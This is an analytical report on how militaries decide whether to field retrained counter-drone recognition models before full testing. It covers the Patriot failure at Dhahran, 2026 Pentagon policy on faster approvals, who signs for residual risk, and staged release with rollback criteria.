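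A force can avoid choosing a weight by setting a fixed limit on civilian harm before it applies the rule. For example, it might reject any update that adds more than a one-in-10,000 chance of shooting down a civilian aircraft, whether the update would stop 42 attacks or 4,200.

A fixed limit also determines which tests the team can't skip. If the checks on civilian aircraft take three days, the team runs those first and applies the rule to the remaining 11 days, during which 33 attacks would get through. The force could also restrict how it uses the update, letting the new model sound the alarm at any time but switching the guns off whenever a civilian aircraft is in range.

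Where the opponent's drones hit homes as well as bases, attacks that get through during the wait may also kill civilians. A limit only on civilian deaths caused by the force's own guns could therefore increase total civilian deaths. There is still a good case for such a limit, because a force is directly responsible for what its own weapons hit. But officials should work out how many attacks get through because of the limit, and reconsider it if the number is large.

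US forces ran into something like a fixed limit in Texas in February 2026. Border agency staff near El Paso fired a Pentagon laser at what they took for drug cartel drones. The targets were metallic party balloons, according to The Cipher Brief, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of the city's airport. Later that month the military shot down a border agency drone with a laser, as Funk and Toropin (2026) reported in *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*, and the FAA closed more airspace. The limit was close to fixed because the FAA could close airspace regardless of how many real drones the laser was stopping.

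The Pentagon and the FAA then agreed to test the laser together (Ding, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*, 2026). An Army laser joined border operations on 24 August (WBAP, *Lasers, Not Missiles*, 2026). The Army says it destroyed 11 drones and cut drone activity by 75% (Ryan, *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*, 2026). That figure covers about two weeks at most, and some of the drones may have moved elsewhere. In November five federal departments agreed on a joint process for evaluating counter-drone technology. *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists a completed safety assessment of the laser among the work behind it.

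### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defence battery was protecting the air base there but never engaged the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a timing error in the battery's software.

Once a Patriot radar detects a possible target, the computer predicts where the target will be next and looks only in that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the target's speed and on the system's clock, which counted tenths of a second. To convert the count into seconds, the computer multiplied it by one-tenth. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, and the computer stored it with only 24 binary digits, so the result was slightly too small. The error grew for as long as the system stayed on:

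| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, a clock error shifted Patriot's range gate so far that the system would search the wrong place and lose a Scud, whether or not Iraq knew about the error. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The Army had designed Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to Mach 2, and expected each battery to run for a few hours before moving. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries generally stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at about Mach 5.

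The Army had found the problem two weeks earlier:

| Date in February 1991 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 | The Patriot project office in Alabama receives Israeli data showing that the range gate shifts by 20% after eight hours |
| 16 | The office releases corrected software |
| 21 | The office warns users that very long run times can shift the range gate, without saying how long is too long |
| 25 | The Scud hits the barracks |
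| 26 | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

A late update can leave troops exposed, but the Dhahran case is weak evidence for skipping tests. The software arrived 15 days after the Israeli data did, and ten of those days came after its release. Army officials told GAO that they needed that time to arrange air and ground transport in a war zone. Testing may have taken up some of the first five days. Saving two days at any step would have brought the software to Dhahran on 24 February, and installing it took only an hour or two.

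The Army also had a remedy that needed no new software. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so restarting every eight hours would have taken less than five minutes a day. But officials assumed nobody ran a battery long enough to lose a target, and they didn't use the Israeli data to work out how long that would take. A message telling crews to restart every eight hours would have been more useful than the vague warning they got.

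Too much caution had already slowed the discovery of the error. US commanders had portable data recorders but decided not to connect them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and their data revealed the error.

An earlier wartime update probably helped cause the failure. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, *SIAM News*, 1992) points out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are slightly wrong in the same way, the errors almost cancel out. One of the changes made to handle fast missiles introduced a more accurate time conversion, but the programmers didn't add it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled. A test that ran the system for a day before sending it a simulated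 Scud might have exposed this. The Army carried out an endurance test after the attack.

Counting all 28 deaths as a result of the delay would also be wrong, because a battery with the corrected software might still have missed the Scud. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that key documents did not support the Patriot project manager's claim of success against 70% of the Iraqi Scuds.

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot units performed well against simple Iraqi missiles but also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen, according to *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), a study by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). A team that had learned only from Dhahran, and tested only for missed missiles, would not have been checking whether the system might fire on friendly aircraft.

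### The autumn 2026 memorandum

Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum, dated 28 September 2026 and published on 2 October, requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk. Officials who deny a request must send their reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace*, every obstacle to approval needs a named owner, a timeline and a route for escalation.

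The memorandum allows interim approvals where testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable, and tells officials to draw on earlier approvals and test data for comparable systems. The services cannot repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent reported in October that the task force will keep shared hazard assessments and approved mitigations for these reviews.

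The corrected copy of 5 November calls a delay or denial a "risk of inaction". Vincent reports that the correction removed references to a deputy general counsel and routed completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead.

The best argument for the memorandum is that officials otherwise have a personal reason to wait. Investigators can trace an accident to the person who approved a defective system, but they will rarely trace a successful drone attack to the person who asked for two more weeks of testing. If waiting would let 42 attacks through and the expected harm from a defect equals that of ten attacks, the official should approve the update. An official who expects blame only for the defect may still prefer to wait, but having to record the delay as a risk makes waiting harder.

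Some delays produce no evidence about whether a system works. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that, as of May 2025, the Pentagon's policy office and the military services kept separate, conflicting lists of the facilities that counted as covered for counter-drone purposes. If a base has to wait while officials settle which list is right, each day does as much harm as a day's delay for testing but doesn't reduce the chance of a defect. The force should cut this kind of delay first.

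The ban on repeating safety reviews makes sense for an unchanged system in the same use, since a second review would be unlikely to find anything new. It is much riskier for a retrained model. If officials decide that retraining isn't a material change and skip the review, they are in effect assuming without evidence that it can't have introduced a new safety defect.

Unanswered requests go to the Secretary's office after 30 days, which is too slow for urgent updates. In the worked example, full testing would finish after 14 days, and if an official ignored the request, 90 attacks would get through before it reached the Secretary's office. A unit that updates its models every few weeks needs unanswered requests to escalate within days.

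The memorandum doesn't authorise compromises to the safety of the public or service members. This could work as a fixed limit, but it is hard to apply literally because even an interim approval with "low or manageable" risk adds some danger. So officials need to decide in advance how much added risk counts as a compromise.

A record of delays and denials can also create the opposite bias if nobody keeps a similar record of approvals. Officials who approve an update early should write down which tests they skipped, what chance of a defect they assumed and how much harm they thought the defect could do. Reviewers could then compare those estimates with what happened.

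### Trust and the cuts to the test office

Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the last two directors of the Pentagon's operational test office, argue in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that cutting tests can slow a force down. They call this "the speed of trust". Commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know, so new equipment may arrive sooner but go into real use later.

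Distrust reduces the daily benefit in the rule. Suppose the update would stop three more attacks a day if crews always relied on it, but they rely on a partly tested update 50% of the time and a fully tested one 90% of the time. If the opponent changes its drones every 90 days, a partly tested update fielded on day 16 is useful for 74 days and stops 111 attacks. A fully tested update fielded on day 30 is useful for 60 days and stops 162. Waiting is better here even if the update has no defects. Early fielding would be better only if crews relied on the partly tested update at least 73% of the time.

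This argument is stronger against cancelling tests than against postponing them. If testers finish the postponed tests during the first 14 days of service, and crews then trust the update as much as a fully tested one, early fielding stops 183 attacks. An accident in those 14 days could still damage trust for much longer. The border laser may be an example. Two mistaken shots led to airspace closures and joint tests before the Army reported its results in September, but nobody knows whether testing with the FAA first would have put the laser into regular use sooner.

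Schmidt and Guertin also warn that crews can trust an untested system too much, especially when AI gives confident but wrong answers. This adds to the harm side of the rule, because a crew that relies on the model's alarm may stop watching the sky. They don't measure how testing changes what commanders do, and as former directors they are naturally sympathetic to their old office. Still, they want units to field small changes alongside proven systems, in a controlled and reversible way, and they don't argue for slow updates.

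Defenders of testing also dispute that it causes most delays. The test office's 2014 study looked at 115 programmes that had fallen behind schedule, most by at least six months. Defects found in testing contributed to the delay in 87 cases, while problems with running the tests contributed in 26, always alongside some other cause. *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011) describes an earlier review of 40 programmes that reached a similar conclusion. The Pentagon's top weapons buyer and its top tester both signed the memo presenting that conclusion. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) found that the test office's oversight had caused only limited increases in cost and schedule.

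These studies covered major weapon programmes, where a few weeks of testing add little to years of repairs. For the post's update, testing takes most of the response time, so it can be the main cause of delay. The studies still help in calculating the days saved, which should include only the time spent testing, because the force would have to repair a serious defect whether it found it before or after fielding.

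The Pentagon has since cut the office that did the 2014 study. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that the law did not require, which he said were redundant and slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save $300 million a year. The order cut the office's civilian positions from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's breakdown by area adds up to 45 positions in January 2026, so the office has regained some.

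GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had to take on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Their warning is not a count of defective weapons, and it may have been influenced by their colleagues' recent job losses, but they are also best placed to notice what the office no longer checks.

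The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO, though some of the programmes it dropped had been cancelled or merged. Coverage is especially thin among programmes on a fast track to fielding. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026).

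The office has also taken its public reports off its website, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth asking him to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Removing the reports affects public scrutiny more directly than commanders' trust, because the military can still share test results internally.

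The cuts matter to the post's decision even if the test office would never have reviewed an update this small. The memorandum saves time by letting officials reuse other units' test results and grant interim approval when testing supports it. An official who doubts those results has to either guess the chance of a defect or repeat the tests, which would use up the days the memorandum was meant to save.

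## Deciding who accepts the residual risk

The air-defence post can use the decision rule to judge whether early fielding is likely to do less harm than waiting, but the update still carries residual risk, and somebody has to answer for it. *Risk acceptance* is the recorded decision by a named official to use a system despite its residual risk. The choice of official can change the decision, because the post's commander loses people while the update waits, whereas a programme manager in another country may read about those losses in a weekly summary. Kapusta and colleagues count a system as assured only once the relevant stakeholders have accepted the case for it, but they don't prescribe roles, so each force has to decide who those stakeholders are.

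### How the Pentagon's safety standard picks a signatory

MIL-STD-882E deals with one hazard at a time. Once analysts have rated its severity and probability, they read the risk level from a matrix, which NDIA (National Defense Industrial Association) slides reproduce:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
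| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard classes a mishap that could kill someone as catastrophic. An appendix suggests minimum probabilities for its likelihood levels: "frequent" starts at one in ten, "probable" at one in 100, "occasional" at one in 1,000 and "remote" at one in a million.

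The risk level determines who signs. Under the acquisition policy quoted in NDIA slides from the time of the 2012 standard, a service's acquisition executive accepts High risks, a programme executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the programme manager accepts Medium and Low ones. The standard's current edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still leaves who signs to the Pentagon's acquisition instructions. The Pentagon began replacing programme executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives" in late 2025, so a team should check the current titles before it needs a signature.

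A representative of the system's users takes part throughout and must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. According to NDIA (2015) slides, this lets operators and maintainers block a risk they find unacceptable. They have no such veto over Medium and Low risks.

Since March 2007, Pentagon policy has required the official to accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. An older version of the standard defined residual risk as whatever was left after a programme had carried out or exhausted all its mitigations, which could delay the signature until after people had started using the system. At the post, the official must now sign before the retrained model's first night in use, even if testing will continue for weeks.

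An official must also accept the revised risk if mishap reports or user feedback show that it is higher or lower than people thought, according to AcqNotes' *Element 7 “Accept risk and document”*, which quotes the standard. The government must keep the system configuration and the supporting documents for the life of the system. Programmes can settle much of this early. According to NDIA slides, the first of the standard's eight steps includes describing in writing how officials will accept risks and how users will agree to them.

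### When nobody knows the probability

Suppose 40 friendly aircraft pass the post in 90 days, and the operator wrongly confirms one in 100 of the model's mistakes. The hazard is that the guns fire on one of those aircraft, which is catastrophic. The post has flown six friendly aircraft past the retrained model without an error. Three analysts could use the same results and send the update to three different officials:

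| What the analyst assumes | Chance of firing on a friendly aircraft in 90 days | Rating | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the six new flights count, so the model could be wrong up to 39% of the time | About 1 in 7 | Frequent, High | Acquisition executive |
| The old evidence counts in full, so the model is wrong at most once in 1,000 | 1 in 2,500 | Remote, Serious | Programme executive officer |
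| As above, and a check of aircraft transponders stops 99.9% of wrong shots | 1 in 2.5 million | Improbable, Medium | Programme manager |

Whoever decides how much weight to give the old evidence can therefore decide who signs for the risk. A programme manager who wants to keep the authority to sign has a reason to give that evidence more weight, so an independent tester should set the rating.

The risk level also depends on the period assessed. On the second analyst's assumptions, the chance of firing on a friendly aircraft is about one in 600 over a year, which raises the rating to "occasional" and the level to High. If the team assesses each update over its own 90 days, four consecutive updates can each count as Serious without anyone formally accepting the High risk they add up to.

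An opponent can also change a hazard's probability after the official has signed. If it starts flying drones along the friendly helicopters' usual route at dusk, the crew will face more cases that are easy to confuse and have less time for each. The team should rate a hazard as if the opponent had already found the worst weakness that testing revealed. That rating still leaves out weaknesses nobody has found, which is a good reason to send a rating near a boundary to the higher official.

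The matrix also normally leaves out the deaths that result when the old model misses an enemy drone. It rates mishaps, which are unintentional events, and these deaths count as poor performance rather than a safety risk. An official who sees only the matrix therefore can't compare the risks of the update with the harm the old model is already failing to prevent. The counter-drone memorandum's "risk of inaction" partly fills this gap.

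*MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) includes a mandatory section on software that lets analysts set the risk level without a failure rate. They combine the severity of the mishap with how much control the software has to assign a class from 1 to 5. Each of the first four classes requires a set amount of analysis and testing. If the programme hasn't finished that work, the risk counts as High for class 1, Serious for class 2, Medium for class 3 and Low for class 4. This method suits expedited updates well because they are defined by unfinished testing.

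At the post, the model supplies information and an operator decides whether to fire. An analyst could reasonably put it in class 3, so the programme manager would accept the risk of the skipped tests. If the guns fired without confirmation, the model would be in class 1 and that decision would go to the acquisition executive. But an operator who has four seconds to confirm and sees only the model's picture is a weak check on the model. The team should time the operators in a realistic raid before it relies on their confirmation to justify class 3. Class 1 also requires analysis of the code, which shows little when the behaviour comes from a network's weights.

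### Duty holders in Britain

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had most probably reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case that should have identified the danger. Its main contractor, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but the project team and its independent adviser accepted the work anyway. Many people assumed the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for decades. Responsibility was spread across so many posts and committees that it was hard to say who owned the risk.

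Britain responded with a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, and with named *duty holders*. A delivery duty holder, often the commander of an air station, is personally accountable for the risk to life from flying there. An operating duty holder supervises several of them, and the head of the service is the senior duty holder. Each must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and can stop flying. If the remaining risk is too high for them to accept, they must pass it up the chain.

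Under the American matrix, the people who buy and maintain the equipment sign for the residual risk, while under the British system the people who use it do. A duty holder at the post could reduce the risk immediately by changing when the guns may fire, whereas a programme manager could order more training data but has no authority over the guns. The weakness of the British system is that duty holders depend on a separate procurement organisation for their technical evidence, so one who received a safety case as poor as the Nimrod's might still sign it.

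### Cybersecurity approval and senior review

The official who grants an authority to operate accepts the cybersecurity risk of running software on a military network. This official can delegate almost all the preparation to a deputy but must make the decision personally. The approval normally expires within three years and can carry conditions. The same rules could be useful for safety acceptance. But an authority to operate doesn't establish whether the recogniser can tell a helicopter from a drone, and a busy commander may assume that "authorised" means it can.

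In the senior review of autonomous weapons, three officials in effect accept the residual risk. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to verify before fielding, among other things, that someone is monitoring for changes in the inputs and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The weapon must meet its mission objectives with "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements, rather than the lowest possible risk, which it could achieve by never firing. The directive leaves the reviewers to decide what is acceptable.

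Any of the reviewing officials can request the urgent-need waiver from the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The waiver removes the senior approvals and the checks that go with them, so in effect one official accepts the risk instead of three. The directive's separate requirements for testing, legal review and operator training still apply. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, an enacted law requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration.

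The pending update of the directive could change these arrangements, since, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, its stated aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". For now, a team that isn't sure whether its weapon needs the review can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, which was set up under the directive to advise on this.

### New responsibilities in 2026

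The post's system probably also falls under a new official, the portfolio manager for unmanned systems. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) created the role in a memorandum of 29 June, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The memorandum covers smaller aerial drones, autonomy software and counter-drone systems, among others, but excludes existing major programmes. The portfolio manager makes the main acquisition decisions, sets safety certification standards, oversees operational testing and can halt the fielding of a system.

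This makes it easier to find someone with the power to fix a problem. It also means the official who has to deliver systems quickly sets the safety standard and oversees the tests. The memorandum's message to the rest of the department is that "speed of execution is paramount". Commanders keep authority over how forces operate, so the portfolio manager can stop an update from reaching the post but can't tell the crew when to hold fire.

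Developers also have new responsibilities. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), the instruction in force since 8 September, makes them "fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of any code they generate or modify with AI. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Harper took this to suggest that staff could be held responsible if things go wrong.

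The rule clearly applies if an engineer uses a coding assistant to rewrite the post's firing controls. It fits a retrained recogniser less well, because the new weights come from training and aren't code in the ordinary sense. The instruction's separate rules on benchmarks cover the recogniser's performance. The instruction also requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.

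Being accountable for the quality of code is different from accepting the risk of using it. A developer can answer for whether the firing controls wait for an operator's confirmation, but has no authority to decide whether the guns should be live near a helicopter route. Even accountability for quality can become a formality, as when a developer approves 2,000 lines of AI-written code in four hours, which leaves about seven seconds to check each line.

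### Comparing five possible signatories

A good signatory would know the evidence, have the power to reduce the risk, share in the harm, answer for the decision afterwards and have time to make it. None of the obvious candidates meets all five tests:

| | Knows the evidence | Can reduce the risk | Shares the harm | Answers afterwards | Has time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Yes | By changing the system | No | Partly | Usually |
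| Field commander | Rarely in detail | By changing its use | Yes | Yes | Can act fast but has little time to read |
| Independent tester | Yes | No | No | For the testing | Usually |
| Senior civilian official | From summaries | Yes, with money and orders | No | Yes, to elected leaders | Rarely |
| Supplier | Knows the model well | By changing the model | Financially | Under the contract | Yes |

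The **programme manager** can read the test report, question the engineers and pay for another week of flights. Few other officials could reduce an unacceptable risk to an acceptable level so directly. But programme managers also answer for budgets and schedules, and a late update may be more likely to damage their careers than a small risk of an accident. They don't live at the post, and may have changed jobs by the time an accident happens. These are good reasons for the standard to limit them to accepting Medium and Low risks.

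A field commander has the best moral claim to the decision. The commander's own troops may die if the update is late, and the commander is responsible if the guns hit a friendly aircraft. Commanders already accept similar risks when they send out a patrol or choose a route. They also know local facts that no test report contains, such as when the medical helicopter usually lands.

The commander sees the damage from missed drones every morning, but the helicopter accident hasn't happened yet, so its risk is harder to see. Many commanders acting separately can also create a risk that none of them would accept alone. If 20 posts each accept a 2% chance of shooting down a civilian aircraft, the chance that at least one does so is 33%. Combatant commanders can't treat the decision as purely their own, because Directive 3000.09 requires them to use these weapons in ways consistent with the weapons'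 testing and certification.

An **independent tester** knows the evidence best and gains nothing from early fielding, so a refusal to sign probably means there is a real problem. But signing would weaken the tester's independence, because a tester who had approved a system would have a reason to play down later results that made the approval look careless. The tester would also have the same personal reason to wait as any official who expects blame only for accidents. It is better to have the tester summarize the evidence in a document that nobody else may edit, and let someone else decide.

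The democratic argument for a **senior civilian official** is that decisions that put airline passengers or a host country's citizens at risk shouldn't rest only with the people the weapon protects. A senior official can also look across all 20 posts, redirect money and explain the decision to the legislature. But if a department has 50 models and each needs four expedited updates a year, the official would receive about four requests a week on top of other work. The official would only skim a summary of most requests, so whoever wrote the summary would in effect make the decision.

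The **supplier** knows the most about how the model learned and can repair it fastest. A contract can also make the supplier pay for defects, which gives it a reason to be careful. But the supplier earns money when the force accepts an update, and it has no authority to expose soldiers or civilians to danger. US courts also may not hold it liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from design-defect claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The last condition suggests that the supplier should sign a full list of what it changed and every weakness it knows of.

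The best person to sign for the remaining risk is someone who can restrict or stop the system's use and whose authority matches the severity of the possible harm. The commander can sign for harm to the post's own crew. Once the guns could kill people from outside the unit, a more senior official who oversees both the programme and the posts should sign, with the commander's agreement. The tester and supplier should sign for the facts they provide.

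### People who bear the risk without signing

The American standard gives the gun crew a representative, at least for Serious and High risks. That person should have spent time at a post recently, because somebody from headquarters may not know how crews use the alarm. Soldiers accept danger in general when they serve, but they haven't agreed to a particular untested model. They also can't protect themselves from weaknesses they don't know about, so the crew should hear about the known ones before the first shift. Troops have limited ways to hold officials responsible later. The US Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States* generally bars service members from suing the government for injuries that arise from their service, but in 2013 Britain's Supreme Court allowed some claims over military equipment to proceed.

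Allied troops are worse placed, because they have no vote in another country's safety process. Gallego's letter lists allies and partners among those a rapid revision of the directive could endanger. At the post, an allied helicopter squadron could supply recordings of its aircraft for the test set and receive the results for those aircraft. If the squadron objects, the official can still accept the risk but should have to answer the objection in writing. Because it has been told about the risk, the squadron can then change its routes.

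Civilians can't give meaningful agreement. Passengers on a passing aircraft don't know that the model exists, and publishing its weaknesses would help the opponent. Someone such as the aviation authority or an officer whose job is to reduce civilian harm should therefore argue for them. This representative shouldn't report to the programme manager or the post's commander. A fixed limit on added civilian risk protects civilians better than representation does, because it doesn't depend on how well a representative argues.

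### Why a signature doesn't change the law of war

Risk acceptance is an agreement within a government about who may proceed, and it doesn't bind the people at risk. The law still requires anyone who plans or carries out an attack to distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and stop the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. Neither an official's acceptance of the risk nor a legal review of the weapon removes those duties. Directive 3000.09 states that anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

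Suppose the acceptance record notes that the model often mistakes helicopters for drones at dusk. An operator who can see that an object is a helicopter must not fire, regardless of what the screen shows or who approved the model. A commander who has read the record also knows of a feasible precaution, such as checking the flight schedule before firing. If the commander ignores that precaution and the guns hit a medical helicopter, the signed risk acceptance is no defence, and the record is evidence that the commander knew about the danger.

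Whether a mistake is unlawful depends largely on the information reasonably available to the people involved at the time, so a crew that took sensible precautions and still made an honest error may have broken no rule. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and can't pass that responsibility to the supplier, a developer or the official who signed.

### One update under three arrangements

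Suppose testers finish the shortened tests of the retrained model on day 13, counting from the new drone's first flight. The old model is letting through three more attacks a day than the new one would. In 300 recordings of friendly aircraft, the new model mistook one helicopter for a drone. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000, the most the approval allows, would make at least one in 300 recordings about 26% of the time, so this mistake alone doesn't prove that the new model exceeds the limit. But it occurred in one of only ten recordings that showed helicopters at dusk.

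If the true error rate at dusk is one in ten, the danger is serious. Suppose 20 helicopters arrive at dusk in the next 90 days, and the operator, who sees the same poor picture, confirms one in ten of the mistakes. There is then an 18% chance that the guns fire on at least one helicopter.

**The commander signs alone.** The commander approves the update that evening, and the post is running it by day 14, after three more attacks have got through. The test summary reports one mistake in 300 and leaves the details, including the dusk result, to an appendix. With ten minutes to read the summary, the commander misses the dusk result and doesn't warn the crew to hold fire whenever a helicopter is due. Nobody counts the updates either, so the upper bound on missed drones could rise from 1.0% to 2.2% over four of them, as in the earlier calculation, without anyone deciding to accept the increase.

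**The acquisition official signs alone.** The official's staff find the dusk result and order four days of helicopter tests, which confirm it. The request also spends six days in a queue, so the update reaches the post on day 24, after 33 more attacks have got through. The official doesn't know the helicopter schedule, so he or she bans the guns from firing for two hours every evening. This protects the helicopters, but the opponent may soon notice that the guns don't fire at dusk.

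**Authority depends on severity.** The commander may approve uses that put only the post's own crew at risk. The acquisition official decides on any use that could make the guns hit someone else, and has three days to do so and needs the commander's agreement. On day 13 the commander lets the new model sound the alarm, on condition that crews fire only at drones they have identified by eye. This stops two of the three extra attacks a day. On day 16 the official approves using the model with the guns, except when a scheduled helicopter is in range. The post makes the change on day 17, after six more attacks have got through.

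| | Commander alone | Acquisition official alone | Split by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model in use | Day 14 | Day 24 | Alarm on day 14, guns on day 17 |
| Extra attacks after day 13 | 3 | 33 | 6 |
| Danger to helicopters at dusk | 18% over 90 days if nobody mentions the test result | Very low | Low if the crew has the right schedule |
| Cost of the restriction | None | No guns for two hours every evening | No guns while a scheduled helicopter is in range |

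The split arrangement does well here partly because the alarm is useful without the guns. If it weren't, 12 extra attacks would get through instead of six. The split also relies on the official to answer on time. If three days pass without an answer, the request should go up a level, and the approval should continue to cover only the alarm.

Finally, the arrangement limits how many expedited updates can be made in a row. In the example, the bound on missed drones passes 2% with the third update. The force could allow two in a row and send the third to the next official up for approval, with a dated plan for full qualification. A complete ban on a third update could leave the post with a model that no longer works. Requiring the higher official's approval ensures that someone who controls money and test ranges knows the evidence is getting weaker.

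### What an acceptance record contains

The record should fit on a page or two, with the test reports attached. A commander has to be able to read it during a bad week, and an investigator has to be able to reconstruct the decision years later. For the split arrangement, the post's record might read as follows:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact version and place | Recogniser version 4.2, with the digital fingerprint of its file; this post's cameras and radar only |
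| Permitted use | Alarm at all times; guns only after an operator confirms, and never while a scheduled helicopter is in range |
| Hazard and risk level | Guns fire on a friendly aircraft; High without the helicopter restriction |
| Evidence | 300 recordings of friendly aircraft with one mistake; six friendly flights with none |
| Evidence weight and who chose it | 0.5 for older drones and 0 for the new airframe; chosen by the test director |
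| Tests skipped | The remaining 14 days of the full test plan, listed by name |
| Known weaknesses | Mistook one of ten helicopters at dusk for a drone |
| Harm from waiting | About three extra attacks a day |
| Protective measures | The air liaison officer gives the crew the helicopter schedule every afternoon and reports changes by radio |
| People at risk | Gun crew: representative agrees. Allied squadron: objects to unscheduled flights at dusk, and will now radio ahead |
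| Expedited updates since full qualification | Two; upper bound on missed drones now about 1.8%, up from 1.0% |
| End of the approval | After 30 days, or at once if the model mistakes another friendly aircraft for a drone |
| Signature | Name, position, date and time, with the commander's agreement |

Each protective measure needs a named owner. The restriction on the guns depends entirely on the helicopter schedule, and if the liaison officer goes on leave without a replacement, the crew again faces the risk that the official refused to accept. The record should also include disagreements. If the test director advised against the update, the official may still have had good reasons to approve it, but later readers need to see both the advice and the reasons.

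An individual has to sign, rather than an office, so that someone can later explain what they knew at the time. But officers change jobs every two or three years, and the model may stay in service after the signatory has left. The successor should read the record and sign it themselves within a week or so of taking over. Otherwise, a model could be guarding the post on the authority of someone who no longer has the power to switch it off.

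## Releasing in stages, withdrawing approval and finishing the skipped tests

Suppose 20 posts use the same recogniser and the official has approved the retrained model for all of them. The update can still go to a few posts first, in a *staged release*, so that a defect the shortened tests missed does less harm before someone notices it.

### Four stages

The force should agree the criteria for each stage before the release begins. For the 20 posts, they might be:

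| Stage | Go on when | Pause when | Return to the old version when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run at three posts for three nights | The new model finds clearly more of the new drones | Its errors cluster on one type of object | The old model is still in charge, so there is nothing to reverse |
| Live at three posts | About 100 engagements reveal no serious defect | Misses rise on an old type of drone | The model mistakes a friendly aircraft for a drone, or the alarm fails |
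| Live at ten posts | The total reaches 300 engagements with no serious defect | One post does much worse than the rest | As above, or total misses exceed the old model's |
| Live at all 20 posts | Testers finish the skipped tests | The opponent changes its drones again | As above |

In the silent run, the new model receives the same camera and radar data as the old one, but its answers go only into a log. If each post detects 400 objects a night, three posts produce 3,600 comparisons in three nights. The silent run puts nobody at risk as long as the post's computer can run both models without delaying the alarm. But the log can't show whether crews will act on the new model's warnings or how the opponent will respond to them.

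When the new model goes live, the old one should keep running in the background, so that the team can compare both on the same drones and the crew can switch back if needed. Comparing posts that run different versions is less reliable, because one post may have had an easier week. Microsoft checks false positives, performance and reliability in each group of devices before it sends security updates to a wider group.

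### How many engagements are enough

If a defect shows in 1% of engagements, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* engagements is 1 − 0.99^n. That is 63% for 100 engagements and 95% for 300, assuming that someone notices the defect every time it shows. If crews notice only half the cases, the chance for 300 engagements falls to 78%.

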